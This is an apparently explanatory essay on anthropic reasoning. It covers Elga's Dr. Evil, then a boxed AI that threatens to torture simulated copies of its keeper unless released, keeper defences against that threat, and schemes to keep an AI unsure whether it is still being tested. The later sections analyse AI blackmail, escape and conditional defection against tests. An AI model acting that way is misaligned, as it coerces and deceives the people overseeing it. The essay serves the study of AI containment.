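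He illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Hartry Field. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that their experiences come from a program about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If he is confident that some of the brains have experiences just like his, he should wonder whether he is one of them. If very many of them do, he should be confident that he is.

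So it matters a great deal whether Dr. Evil knows that Dup exists or merely imagines him. If he merely imagines Dup, he has to imagine the laboratory too, and he can dismiss both as far-fetched. He cannot do so once he knows that both exist.

### Deriving a credence of one half

To derive the number, Elga goes back to Al and his duplicate and adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it while Al sleeps and duplicate him whichever way it lands, so adding the coin should not change Al's credence that he is the original.

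When Al wakes, there are four possibilities: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), and tails and he is the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims about Al's credences.

1. His credence in heads should be 10%, because he knew the coin's chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should stay at 10%, because the coin did not affect who was duplicated.
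3. If he learned that either HA or TD was true, his credence in heads should also be 10%.

If the same letters stand for the credences, the second claim is that HA / (HA + TA) = 0.1, and the third is that HA / (HA + TD) = 0.1. Therefore TA = TD. By the first claim, TA + TD = 0.9, so each is 0.45. It then follows from the second claim that HA = 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for HD.

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
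|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |
| Total | 50% | 50% |

The first two claims are fairly uncontroversial. To defend the third, Elga changes the experiment so that only one person wakes up. The researchers put the duplicate into a coma if the coin lands heads and Al into a coma if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that either HA or TD is true, which is the information in the third claim.

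Elga argues that this person learns nothing about the coin by waking, because someone was going to wake in exactly this state however it landed. If he instead trusted his memories of being Al, he would be relieved to conclude that the coin had landed heads. But Al can work out the night before that whoever wakes will have those memories, and that the coin will probably land tails.

### Is waking up evidence about the coin?

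In *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil* (2018), Marcoci argues that Elga's derivation relies on a mistake familiar from the Monty Hall problem. In this game-show puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and offers her the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong that often, and the host must then leave the door with the prize closed. Many people see no reason to switch because they overlook how the host chose and think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize. In his thesis, *Formal explorations in collective and individual rationality* (2017), Marcoci extends this criticism to all existing justifications of the restricted principle.

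The comparison suggests testing the coma case by asking how likely Al's waking was on each outcome. He wakes on heads if he is Al and on tails if he is the duplicate. If he is 90% confident that he is Al before he considers the comas, his waking is nine times as likely on heads as on tails, so it is strong evidence for heads. If he started at 50%, his waking is not evidence for either outcome.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, use this dependence to argue that Elga's reasoning is circular. Let a be Al's credence that he is the original before he considers the comas. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads when he wakes should be

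0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

| Starting credence that he is Al (a) | Credence in heads on waking |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

Elga's third claim requires Al's credence in heads to be 10%, which holds only if he starts with a 50% credence that he is Al. If he starts at 90%, the correct figure for heads is 50%, and the derivation using that figure gives 90% again, just as it would return any other starting credence.

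Azhar and his colleagues report that Elga answered in an email exchange that the third claim could stand as an undefended premise, provided it was appealing for reasons other than a prior commitment to indifference. They agree that this would remove the circularity, but they do not find the premise appealing.

It has some appeal of its own. In the coma case, exactly one person wakes however the coin lands, so if the researchers ran the experiment many times, nine in ten of the people who woke would do so after tails. If they all had a credence of 50% in heads, they would be badly wrong as a group. This reasoning does not depend on how Al should divide his credence in the original case. A critic can still say that the frequency concerns whoever happens to wake, while Al is asking about himself, and that no calculation forces him to treat the two questions alike. *On the significance of Wigner's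 Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) points out that the laws of probability do not imply the principle, so any defence of it has to rely on some further assumption that seems plausible.

Despite the charge of circularity, Azhar and colleagues consider the principle reasonable for someone with no evidence favouring either identity. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

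Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the third claim for a different reason. He argues that Al's credence in heads may become indefinite. He imagines that Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, so her credence that the die landed on two is 1/6. She knows nothing about the horses and has no definite credence that any given one will win. Then she hears Mack celebrating next door and realizes that his horse won. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, and her credence that it landed on two becomes as indefinite as her credence that horse two won.

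When Al wakes in the coma case, he likewise learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no definite credence about who he is, he no longer has one about the coin. Elga might reply that Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence, but Weatherson denies that this gives Al a reason to keep it at 10%. He adds that Al will notice various thoughts and sensations when he wakes and won't know whether they bear on which person he is.

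### Objections to the principle itself

Jane's case helps Weatherson only if Al has no definite credence about who he is, which the indifference principle denies. Weatherson argues that Al has none by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. But a possible nuclear attack on an American city this century involves uncertainty, because nobody has good reason to assign it a precise probability. Weatherson thinks people face the same kind of uncertainty about which duplicate they are, and that the indifference principle turns ignorance into a precise guide to action without any evidence.

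He would represent the reader's state of mind by a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8. The reader can give the same range to being Dr. Evil and to being Dup, which treats them equally without setting either probability at 1/2.

He also argues that indifference conflicts with a natural rule of inference. Suppose Dr. Evil captures Odysseus and rolls a fair die. If it lands on six, he tortures Odysseus. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates with the same memories, and rolls again to decide whether to torture both. If he releases them too, he makes four, and so on until a six comes up. A person in this situation could reason that his chance of torture is 1/6. But if the process stops after one round, Dr. Evil tortures the only person involved. If it stops after two rounds, he tortures two of the three, and after three rounds, four of the seven. The share is always above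 half, so by the indifference principle the person's credence in torture should be above 1/2, whatever the total number of people.

Someone who accepts the principle can keep the answer of 1/6 only by denying that if a credence is above 1/2 given each possible total, it must be above 1/2 overall. Weatherson finds the principle less plausible than that rule. The conflict depends on the possibility, which has zero probability, that no six is ever rolled and the duplicates never end. A defender could restrict the principle to cases with a fixed maximum number of duplicates, which would still cover Dr. Evil and Dup, but she would need a reason for the restriction.

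Weatherson also points out that Elga assumes people with indistinguishable experiences have the same evidence. On the theories of evidence Weatherson used against Bostrom, the real Dr. Evil might have evidence that rules out his being Dup. Weatherson does not press this very hard, because Elga would reject those theories and Weatherson gives no independent argument for them here.

In *Indifference*, a post on his blog, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that Elga's restriction to a single world is principled. He asks why it should matter that two possible versions of oneself are in the same world, any more than that they are in the same city. He also objects that a sceptic with enough skill and money could win any argument by building brains in vats that share her opponent's experiences. On his alternative, a person's credence depends on her earlier beliefs as well as her evidence. Dr.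 Evil was sure who he was before the message arrived, so Schwarz thinks he should be unimpressed by it. But on the same approach, it seems that whoever wakes in the coma case should believe that he is Al and that the coin landed heads, which will usually be false.

A more radical objection is that rationality doesn't require any particular division of credence between duplicates. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, contrasts Dr. Evil with a person who wakes without a clock and wonders what time it is. Biological processes determined when that person woke, and her credences can reflect how those processes usually work. No process placed anyone in Dr. Evil's position instead of Dup's, and once the physical facts about both men are settled, there is no further fact for a credence to match. Adlam concludes that any split is permissible as long as it obeys the laws of probability.

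Adlam's distinction may explain why Elga's coma case seems easier than his original one. In the coma case, "the person who wakes" picks out one man, and the coin decides whether he is Al or the duplicate, so credence can follow the coin. When both men wake, there is no such chance event for credence to follow. If Adlam is right, the reader of the Force's message may stay certain that he is Dr. Evil without being irrational, although Dup may do the same and suffer for it. She thinks credences of this kind just encode a person's practical goals, so whether to surrender would depend on what Dr. Evil cares about.

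### What surrender requires

Even someone who accepts Elga's credence of 1/2 needs to know what Dr. Evil wants. Let p be his credence that he is Dup. Let T be how much worse torture would be for him than good treatment, and V how much he prefers destroying the Earth to surrendering. By refusing, he risks an expected loss of p × T. By surrendering, he gives up an expected (1 − p) × V. If he considers only what his own choice causes, he should surrender when

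p > V / (V + T)

If torture matters nine times as much to Dr. Evil as his plan, he should surrender whenever his credence p that he is the duplicate is above 10%. The dispute over the exact credence then makes little difference, because every value in Weatherson's range from 0.2 to 0.8 favours surrender. However, Weatherson also allows a range from 0 to 1, which would not settle whether he should surrender. A fanatic who cares more about the plan than about his own torture would refuse at a credence of 1/2.

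The threat must also be credible. Elga guarantees this by making the Force perfectly honest, but real threats have no such guarantee. If Dr. Evil begins with a credence of only 10% that the duplicate exists, his credence in being Dup is 5% under SSA and about 9% under SIA. Both are below the 10% threshold, so he should launch the bomb. For the threat to deter him, he must also believe that the Force will carry it out after the ten minutes are up, when torturing Dup can no longer save the Earth.

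A prior commitment could defeat the threat. Before any message arrives, Dr. Evil knows that he is the man in the real battlestation. If he cares only about that man, his best rule is to ignore all such messages, since someone else will suffer. Dup would inherit the rule and ignore the message too. A Force that foresaw this would have no reason to make a duplicate. The rule is hard to keep, because a man who decides afresh after reading the message may think that he is the one who will suffer. If Dr. Evil also cares about anyone who shares his psychology, he may not want to make the commitment.

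### A race to create duplicates

Elga admits that he is not entirely comfortable with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could prepare for the message by installing brains in vats in his battlestation. Each brain would have experiences matching his own and would be tortured if it ever surrendered. Dr. Evil would then have a reason to refuse to surrender, because he might be one of these brains.

Suppose the Force's laboratory holds one hostile copy and the battlestation holds 99 friendly ones. Including Dr. Evil himself, 101 observers are reading the message. By the indifference principle, each should assign a credence of 1/101 to being the hostile copy and 99/101 to being a friendly one. Refusing carries about a 1% risk of torture, while surrendering carries about a 98% risk, so Dr. Evil refuses. The Force can respond by making more copies, and he can respond in turn.

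| Hostile copies | Friendly copies | Risk of torture if he refuses | Risk of torture if he surrenders | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | surrender |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 98% | refuse |
| 10,000 | 99 | 99% | 1% | surrender |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | refuse |

Dr. Evil needs far fewer. With h hostile copies, f friendly ones and equally bad torture for all, he should surrender only if h is greater than f + V/T. If V/T is 1/9, as before, one friendly copy is enough to cancel one hostile copy. Against 99 friendly copies, the Force needs 100. Since the Force needs a lead of only one copy, however many there are, each side has a reason to keep building more.

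A referee objected that Dr. Evil believes in the friendly brains only because he remembers installing them, and that if he trusts this memory, he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga answers, as he did about the teddy bear, that the memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil installed the brains but does not show that the person remembering is Dr. Evil.

Weatherson notices an easier way out of the race. As worded, the principle compares situations specified in every detail, including details the observer does not know. If Dr. Evil hears of a new element whose half-life could be any number in some interval, he may give zero credence to each exact value, and so to each fully specified situation. These credences are equal, so he satisfies the principle even if he is certain that he is on the moon. Weatherson suggests a stronger wording that rules this out, and he thinks Elga should accept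 it.

The race also depends on counting identical duplicates separately, which Schneider and Olum accepted only with discomfort. Dr. Evil's decision depends on how many copies he believes exist, so a convincing message about a million fictitious copies would affect it, even though a thousand real hostile brains he had never heard of would not. Elga's Force is honest and cannot bluff, but a less scrupulous one might find it easier to lie about having copies than to build them.

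## A boxed AI that threatens simulated copies of its keeper

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong, who later developed anthropic decision theory, wrote a very short story called *The AI in a box boxes you*, in which a boxed AI makes the kind of threat that the Force made to Dr. Evil. *AI Box Experiments*, an online collection of links, reprints most of the story. A keeper called Dave talks to the AI through a text-only terminal, and it has just failed to persuade him to release it. As he gets up to leave, the AI threatens to create several million perfect conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each one for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out.

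Dave might not care about copies, but the AI adds that it will start every copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, reproduce everything he has experienced since, and torture only the copies that decide not to release it. Then it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

Dr. Evil's doubt about who he was protected the Earth, but Dave's doubt endangers it because he is guarding an AI that may be unaligned. Dave also can't be sure that the AI is honest, although he controls the computer on which any copies would run. If the AI later creates copies that relive this conversation, Dave may already be one of them, so its use of the future tense should not reassure him.

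### What refusing and opening would cost

Let N be the number of copies, T the harm to each tortured copy, and W the loss to the world if the real keeper opens the box. Suppose for now that the AI is telling the truth and that the copies all answer as the keeper does.

Suppose the keeper is impartial and cares about everyone equally. By the indifference principle, his credence that he is a copy is N/(N + 1), in which case refusing leads to harm T. His credence that he is the real keeper is 1/(N + 1), in which case opening the box leads to loss W. He should therefore refuse if W is greater than N × T. He can reach the same answer by policy evaluation, without asking who he is, by comparing the torture of N copies if everyone refuses with the loss of W if everyone opens the box.

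A selfish keeper cares only about what happens to himself. Let w be his loss if he is the real keeper and the AI gets out.

| Keeper | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of opening |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial, using credences | T × N/(N + 1) | W × 1/(N + 1) |
| Impartial, choosing a policy | N × T | W |
| Selfish, deciding after the threat | T × N/(N + 1) | w × 1/(N + 1) |
| Selfish, choosing a rule before the conversation | 0 | w |

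With a million copies, the selfish keeper in the third row sees a 99.9999% chance of torture if he refuses. He will open the box unless the AI's release would be more than a million times worse for him than the torture. In the last row, he is still sure that he is the real keeper and that any copies would be other people, so he prefers a rule of refusing.

The impartial keeper's choice depends on how much torture the AI threatens and how much life its release would destroy. A million copies tortured for a thousand years each would suffer a billion years of torture in total. If the AI's release killed eight billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, the world would lose 320 billion years of life. He should refuse to release it unless a year of torture is more than 320 times as bad as losing a year of life. The AI could respond by threatening a billion copies instead of a million.

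But W should also include whatever the AI would do once it was free. An AI willing to torture a million people to get out might torture many more once it could run them on the world's computers. Opening the box would then be a poor choice even for a keeper who cared only about reducing torture.

### Reasons to doubt that the copies exist

Dave sees only text on a screen, and any program can print a threat. The AI also clearly benefits if he believes it. A common reply to Armstrong's story is that the AI couldn't copy Dave anyway, because a few minutes of typed conversation contain far too little information to reconstruct a brain.

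The reply works well against exact copies, but the AI might not need them. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* describes a version with a trillion simulated beings who remember past lives and believe they are talking to a boxed AI. Those who open the box get endless euphoria, and those who refuse get endless torment. These beings need not resemble the real keeper. An AI could invent a childhood for each one, and a simulated keeper could not compare his memories with the real keeper's.

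Elga's principle does not cover these cases, because the observers' experiences differ. Bostrom's bland indifference principle might cover them, if the keeper has no evidence about whether experiences like his are more often simulated or real. Dave's belief that the AI knows little about him is weak evidence that he is real, because the AI would have given him that belief if he were simulated.

Alternatively, the AI could make the copies later, if it escaped by some other route and gained better computers and more information about its keepers. It might commit itself in advance to torturing copies of anyone who had refused to release it. Other AIs with similar goals might even do this on its behalf. Resetting the computer would not stop those other AIs, but a keeper would need to make several more assumptions to take either threat seriously.

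Computing power limits what the AI can do while it remains in the box, and the people who build the box decide how much it has. Bostrom's estimates for simulating a brain range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so a million copies running in real time would need 10²⁰ to 10²³. In real time, reproducing Dave's last five minutes would take five minutes, but the torture would take a thousand years. To finish the torture in one minute, the computer would have to run about 500 million times faster. So an AI might be able to make its keeper unsure who he is long before it could carry out its threat.

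How much these doubts help a selfish keeper depends on his rule for counting observers. As in the simulation argument, if he thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a million copies of him exist, he should be about 0.1% confident that he is one of them under SSA and about 99.9% confident under SIA. An AI could therefore try to frighten a keeper who uses SIA by claiming a larger number of copies. To resist, he must reduce his credence in the claim at least in proportion to the number claimed. The limits of the hardware justify this reduction for numbers of copies that the box could not run, but not for smaller numbers.

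### Refusing as a settled policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who popularised the idea that an AI could talk its way out of a box, replied to the story that he always presses the reset button in situations like this and so will never be in one. He meant that an AI able to simulate him would know that threatening him would fail and get it switched off, so it would have no reason to try.

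Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability q that its keeper will give in. Let G be what it gains by getting out, L what it loses if the keeper resets it, and k the cost of making and carrying out the threat. The threat is worth making when

q × G > (1 − q) × L + k

If the keeper merely refuses and leaves the AI running, L is zero, so when k is small the threat is worth trying on almost anyone. If G is a million times k, for example, the AI needs only a little more than a one-in-a-million chance that the keeper will yield. If the keeper instead responds by pressing reset, the AI loses its other chances of escape. If those chances are worth a fifth as much to it as immediate release, and k is negligible, it should make the threat only when q is above 1/6.

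This reasoning also changes the impartial keeper's comparison. Let e be the chance that the AI threatens a keeper known to refuse and carries out the threat. A policy of refusal then has an expected harm of e × N × T. A keeper known to give in can expect the AI to threaten him and escape, which causes harm W. If e is 1%, giving in is the better policy only if the total torture, N × T, is more than a hundred times as bad as the AI's release.

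Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, pointed out that by the time the real keeper decides, the AI may already have simulated him, seen that he refuses, and tortured the copies. Pressing reset would not undo this. But treating the AI's earlier actions as settled is also the reasoning that leads people to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Those actions depended on what kind of keeper the AI expected, and if it had expected one who refuses as a rule, it would have had no reason to make the threat. A keeper who reasons causally and decides afresh after reading the message loses that protection, unless he has already made a commitment that he can't easily break.

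If a keeper who is committed to refusing receives the threat anyway, the AI may have predicted him badly, in which case he has little reason to believe that it has copied him accurately. The AI may also be reckless. Or he may be a copy on which the AI is testing the threat before it speaks to the real keeper. If so, his refusal shows the AI that the threat will fail, and it has nothing to gain by torturing him afterwards.

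The AI could fill its simulations with people who are very like the keeper, except that they would open the box. A keeper who is certain he will refuse knows he is not one of them, but someone who has never faced a threat like this may not be so certain.

The AI might also commit to threatening every keeper, whatever his policy, and punishing all who refuse. If neither side backs down, the AI stays in its box and the copies suffer. Whoever makes a commitment known first has the advantage. That would normally be the humans, since they can settle their rule before anyone switches the AI on. The AI might offer to prove that it is committed, but the keeper can decline to read the proof, and he might not understand it if he read it. The AI could then claim that it has also committed to punishing keepers who won't read the proof, but he would need some reason to believe that too, and it is hard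 to see what that could be.

Yudkowsky suggested ignoring blackmail and accepting trades that benefit both sides, although he said he did not know how to derive this rule from existing decision theory. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the AI would have done if it had no hope of influencing the keeper. An offer to stop torturing simulated people is a trade if the AI would have tortured them anyway because it enjoys it, and blackmail if it started only to pressure the keeper. But an AI could have given itself a taste for torture in advance so that its blackmail would pass for a trade.

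A keeper at a terminal cannot investigate an AI's whole history. Vice suggests that a keeper's best hope may be to rigorously ignore certain kinds of blackmail. The simplest such rule is never to open the box because of anything the AI says about copies. The keeper may occasionally miss a genuine trade, but he doesn't have to judge the motives of something cleverer than he is.

### What a simulated keeper's answer can change

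Only the Dave outside the simulations can release the AI, and the AI can't torture him. Some readers concluded that Dave should refuse without worrying, because his answer matters only if he is that Dave, in which case he is safe.

A copy cannot release the AI, which gives a selfish keeper a reason to say yes. He is almost certain that he is a copy, and if he is, saying yes spares him a thousand years of torture and does nothing else. The copy's inability to release the AI is a reason to refuse only for a keeper who cares about the world outside, or who chose his rule while he still knew he was not a copy.

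A copy's answer can still affect the world by influencing what the AI does next. An AI that could run millions of accurate copies of its keeper could try a different message on each and send the real keeper one that worked, without having to threaten anyone. Yudkowsky tried to show how much conversation alone could achieve by playing the AI over a text channel, against people who were sure they would not release it. He had no copies to practise on, but he persuaded at least two people to release it within a couple of hours. *AI Box Experiments* includes the criticism that he won against his own followers and lost against outsiders.

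A search like this would itself create simulated keepers, most of them reading messages that fail. Suppose the AI runs a million trials, a hundred of the copies open the box, and it sends one of those hundred messages to the real keeper. Someone about to open the box then has a 1 in 101 chance of being real, and anyone who isn't tempted is a copy. The rule therefore has to hold when the keeper feels convinced, because only then could his answer release the AI. If he would follow it even then, none of the trials succeeds and the AI has no winning message to send.

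### Simulations that reward refusal

Another reply is for the keeper to arrange for friendly simulations of himself to outnumber the hostile ones. He pledges that if humanity ever builds a superintelligent AI that does what people want, he will ask it to use much of a galaxy to simulate him in this same conversation. The copies that refuse to open the box will get a surprise party and then a blissful life. The boxed AI has only one computer, so it can't run as many copies.

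This is the race that worried Elga, except that the keeper's side does not yet have its computers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity will succeed and run a trillion friendly copies, and that the boxed AI is certainly running a million hostile ones. Under SIA, the keeper's credence depends on the expected number of each kind of copy. The expected number of friendly copies is ten billion, so his credence that he is a hostile copy is only about 0.01%. Under SSA, it is about 99%, because there is a 99% chance that all the copies are hostile. The plan therefore reassures a keeper who uses SIA, but it does very little to reassure one who uses SSA unless humanity is likely to succeed.

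It has other weaknesses. The later civilisation would need a record of the keeper's mind, although people could scan him beforehand more easily than an AI could reconstruct him from text. It would also have to spend a lot of resources keeping its promise after the danger had passed. The reward would not sway a keeper who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture.

### Copies that suffer whatever they answer

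In a harsher version, the AI says that if the real keeper refuses, it will create millions of simulated keepers and torture them all, whether or not they agree to open the box. A copy can no longer save itself by agreeing. A selfish keeper who considers only what his choice causes should refuse, because opening the box would not help him if he is a copy and might harm him if he is real.

An evidential decision theorist may disagree, because her answer could be evidence about whether she is the real keeper or a copy. If the copies are exact, they exist only when the real keeper refuses, and they all refuse too. She is then certainly real if she opens the box and almost certainly a copy if she refuses.

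According to the original argument for this version, it works even if the simulated keepers are nothing like the real one. Whether it does depends on how one counts observers. Suppose the real keeper and a million simulated keepers each decide independently, with a 50% chance of opening the box.

| Simulated keepers | Rule for counting | Credence in being simulated if she opens | Credence in being simulated if she refuses |
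|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | SSA or SIA | 0% | 99.9999% |
| Independent | SSA | 33% | 99.9998% |
| Independent | SIA | 99.9998% | 99.9998% |

The SSA calculation assumes that the reference class contains only keepers in this conversation. Opening the box still looks like good news in that row, because it is evidence that the real keeper opened it and the AI created no simulated keepers. Under SIA, a keeper's answer is no evidence about whether she is simulated, because if the real keeper refused, there are a million more people in her position, and half of them also say yes. So an evidential decision theorist who uses SIA has no selfish reason to open the box unless the simulated keepers' answers are linked to the real keeper's.

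The same reasoning implies that a person could get rich by running simulations. Suppose she decides to simulate a huge number of people making that very decision, and arranges for each of them to receive a billion dollars from nowhere. If she goes ahead, she should expect the money to appear for her too. Most people will take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed, though some people who take one box in Newcomb's problem may accept the conclusion.

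### How closely the copies must match

The narrow channel makes exact copies unlikely, so it matters whether these replies still hold when the AI has only a rough model of its keeper.

| Reply | Does it hold for rough copies? |
|---|---|
| A text channel can't convey a whole person | No, it rules out only close copies |
| A known refuser gives the AI no reason to threaten him | Yes, if the AI can predict his answer |
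| Reset comes too late for copies already tortured | Yes |
| A simulated keeper has no real box to open | Yes |
| The AI could search for persuasive words instead | Yes, if the copies react to words as he does |
| Friendly simulations can outnumber hostile ones | Only if they match his experiences as well as the hostile ones do |

Predicting whether a keeper will open the box takes much less information than reproducing his mind. An AI might learn that he is stubborn from an hour of conversation or from his published opinions. A policy of refusal can therefore protect even keepers whom no AI could copy, provided the AI believes they will follow it.

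### The interests of the copies

Bostrom calls what the AI threatens to do mind crime. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes this as an AI mistreating morally relevant computations within it. In the guide's example, an AI creates simulated people to learn about human psychology, then quickly destroys them. An AI could also simulate people for blackmail, or to make someone outside the computer unsure whether they are inside it.

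If a simulated person is conscious and suffers, how closely he resembles Dave makes no moral difference. An AI might even accidentally create such people while modelling human minds in great detail to answer some ordinary question. Yudkowsky proposed looking for a test that could certify some programs as definitely not people, so that an AI could run only those. The test could return "don't know" for the rest, but it would have to approve enough useful programs to be practical, and nobody knows how to write such a test.

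In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They also propose that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. Together, these claims support multiplying T by N, so that the identical torture of a million identical copies would be a million times as bad as the torture of one.

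Not everyone values identical copies by adding them up. In the discussion of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, one commenter compares two options that each give a person's own simulation a 1% chance of surviving. Under the first, some copy is certain to survive, while under the second there is only a 1% chance that any copy does. The commenter prefers the first option, and someone replies that it is better only if surviving through a copy means anything. If there were a hundred copies, and the second option saved either all of them or none, one copy would survive on average under each option, so someone who simply added up copies would have no preference. Anyone who prefers the first option must therefore value the first surviving copy more than later ones. A keeper who felt the same way about suffering would not accept that a million identical tortures were a million times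 as bad as one.

A keeper who does add them up is easier to extort, because he already cares what happens to the copies. The first half of the AI's threat could move him even if he were certain that he was outside the box, whereas a selfish keeper with the same certainty would ignore it.

Dai raised the same concern about conflicts between AIs. Enemies of an AI that cares about people can threaten it by creating people and hurting them, but an AI that only wants to make paperclips has no such weakness. Others answered that one could threaten to destroy its paperclips, and that either kind of AI would do well to ignore such threats. Dai still thought that the caring AI would be at a disadvantage, because its enemy could do it much more harm than it could do in return, as if one side in a negotiation held a hundred hostages and the other held one. One critic replied that the two AIs' losses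 cannot be compared, and saw no reason to use what would happen if each AI left the other alone as the baseline for measuring them. On this view, an AI can turn down a small offer because it expects a policy of refusing such offers to bring a better one.

A keeper who cares about the copies is not obliged to release the AI. If he would accept torture himself to keep an unaligned AI from escaping, so would accurate copies of him. Each copy makes that choice for itself by refusing, and all of them would want the real keeper to refuse. Their suffering is still just as bad, but he has less reason to think he is sacrificing them against their will.

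### Threats from an AI that does not yet exist

Scott Alexander calls Armstrong's idea "simulation capture" in Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed*. He speculates that two identical copies of a mind might share a single stream of consciousness. In that case, if an AI ran a million copies of someone and then made them slightly different from the original, 99.9999% of that person would be in the simulation. One reader objected that creating a replica on the Moon would then instantly make the person on Earth half as conscious. Alexander imagines powerful AIs in other universes using this method to reward people after death for good behaviour. He compares the idea to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. According to *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014),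 the basilisk caused some readers serious distress, and Yudkowsky thought it would not work but would not explain why in public. The reasons for doubting the boxed AI's threat apply more strongly to the basilisk, because Dave is at least talking to an AI that exists and might have observed him. A future AI can't gain anything by punishing people for what they have already done unless they predicted the punishment and acted on the prediction, so it has no reason to punish anyone who would not have been swayed.

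### What a box leaves exposed

The AI in Armstrong's story threatens the person who has the authority to release it, using only the channel its builders gave it, rather than exploiting a fault in the hardware or the network. A narrower channel would give it less information about that person, but it could still make the threat in a few sentences. The builders could do more by ensuring that no single keeper can open the box. The AI would then gain little by making one keeper doubt whether he is a simulated copy, although it may try to frighten several at once.

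Boxing an AI does not protect minds inside the box, because an AI with enough computing power can commit mind crime without sending any messages out. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will need to govern what happens on any computer capable of housing digital minds. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a private machine, report any crime it found, and then discard its memories of everything else.

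An inspector's report that no copies exist would not tell a keeper whether he is simulated, since the AI could show a simulated keeper a false report. The inspection could still protect both him and the copies if it stopped the AI from running them. Limiting the AI's computing power would help in the same way, because the AI can put a keeper in the position Armstrong describes only if its builders have given it enough computing power to simulate copies of him.

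## Keeping an AI unsure whether it has left its test worlds

Some people have proposed making an AI doubt that it has reached the real world, the reverse of Armstrong's story, in which an AI makes its keeper doubt that he is real. Its builders would raise it in a small simulated world, let it out into a larger one that also turns out to be a simulation, and repeat this several times. When the AI finally reached the real world, it would suspect another test and go on behaving well. One supporter has compared the AI to the innermost of a set of Russian dolls, because it could never tell which world was the last and so would never know when to turn on its makers.

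*Achieving AI alignment through deliberate uncertainty* treats an AI's doubt about whether it has left its test worlds as a backup. The AI should first learn to understand the intent behind each task and to change itself to avoid cheating. In case that fails, it should also be unable to tell when it has broken out of its computer. Even after becoming smarter than humans, it would then assume that the test was still running and that it had to work out for itself how its makers would grade it.

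It is easier to keep an AI unsure whether it is in a simulation than a person. To simulate its keeper, a boxed AI would have to reconstruct the keeper's brain from a few minutes of text, whereas an AI's operators already have a complete copy of the AI. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that an AI perceives the world only through a stream of bits, which its operators can in principle make identical in a test and in reality. The AI could therefore know all about the tests and still not know whether it was in one. A person who thinks that simulated minds have no experiences can conclude from her own experiences that she is not simulated, but an AI cannot use that argument because it runs on a computer either way.

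### When doubt is enough to deter

Suppose an AI wants something that its operators don't. Let p be its credence that it is in a test, L what it would lose by misbehaving in a test, and G what it would gain by misbehaving once free. It has reason to behave when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

which means that p must be above G/(G + L). Dr. Evil's decision to surrender had the same form.

| Gain from misbehaving, compared with the penalty | Credence in a test needed for good behaviour |
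|---|---|
| Equal | above 50% |
| 100 times as large | above 99.01% |
| 10,000 times as large | above 99.99% |
| 1 billion times as large | above 99.9999999% |

An AI that is 99% confident it is in a test will still misbehave if the gain is more than 99 times the penalty. If success would give it control of the world's resources for millions of years, the gain could easily be that large.

*The Simulation Gambit* tries to avoid the problem by arguing that an AI does better by cooperating even in base reality, because conflict with humanity would use up resources and human creativity would be a continuing source of data. If that were true, the AI would cooperate even when it was certain it was no longer being tested. Nobody would need to keep it unsure, because the uncertainty matters only for an AI that could gain by not cooperating.

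An AI might reach a high credence that it is simulated without any nested worlds. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an AI whose reference class includes only AIs, not humans. If it thinks that developers always simulate such AIs before building a real one, or that people will later simulate many early AIs, it should conclude that most AIs like it are simulated. But the paper adds that the AI may still expect to do best by pursuing its goal as if the simulation hypothesis didn't matter. By the inequality above, this expectation would be correct if the AI had enough to gain in the real world.

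The size of the penalty depends on what the AI cares about. If it cares only about results in the real world, deletion during a test costs it nothing except the chance to act there later. Let r be the chance that, if it behaves now, it will eventually get free and take the gain. Then L is r × G, and G cancels from the inequality, leaving

p × r > 1 − p

At a credence of 90%, this AI should behave whenever r is above 1/9. The size of the prize doesn't matter, because a larger prize is also more worth waiting for. But if the AI always behaves, it never takes the prize and its r is zero, so doubt alone cannot make it behave every time.

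### Tests that look like the real task

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what it would do instead. In their model, an operator gives an AI N tests that look exactly like the real task and wipes its memory after each one. Because the AI can't tell the occasions apart, it has to behave well with the same probability, x, on all of them. The operator deploys it only if it behaves in every test, and she has no other way to punish it. Compared with not being deployed, a misaligned AI gains R if it misbehaves in the real task and loses 1 if it behaves. So it expects

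xᴺ × (R(1 − x) − x)

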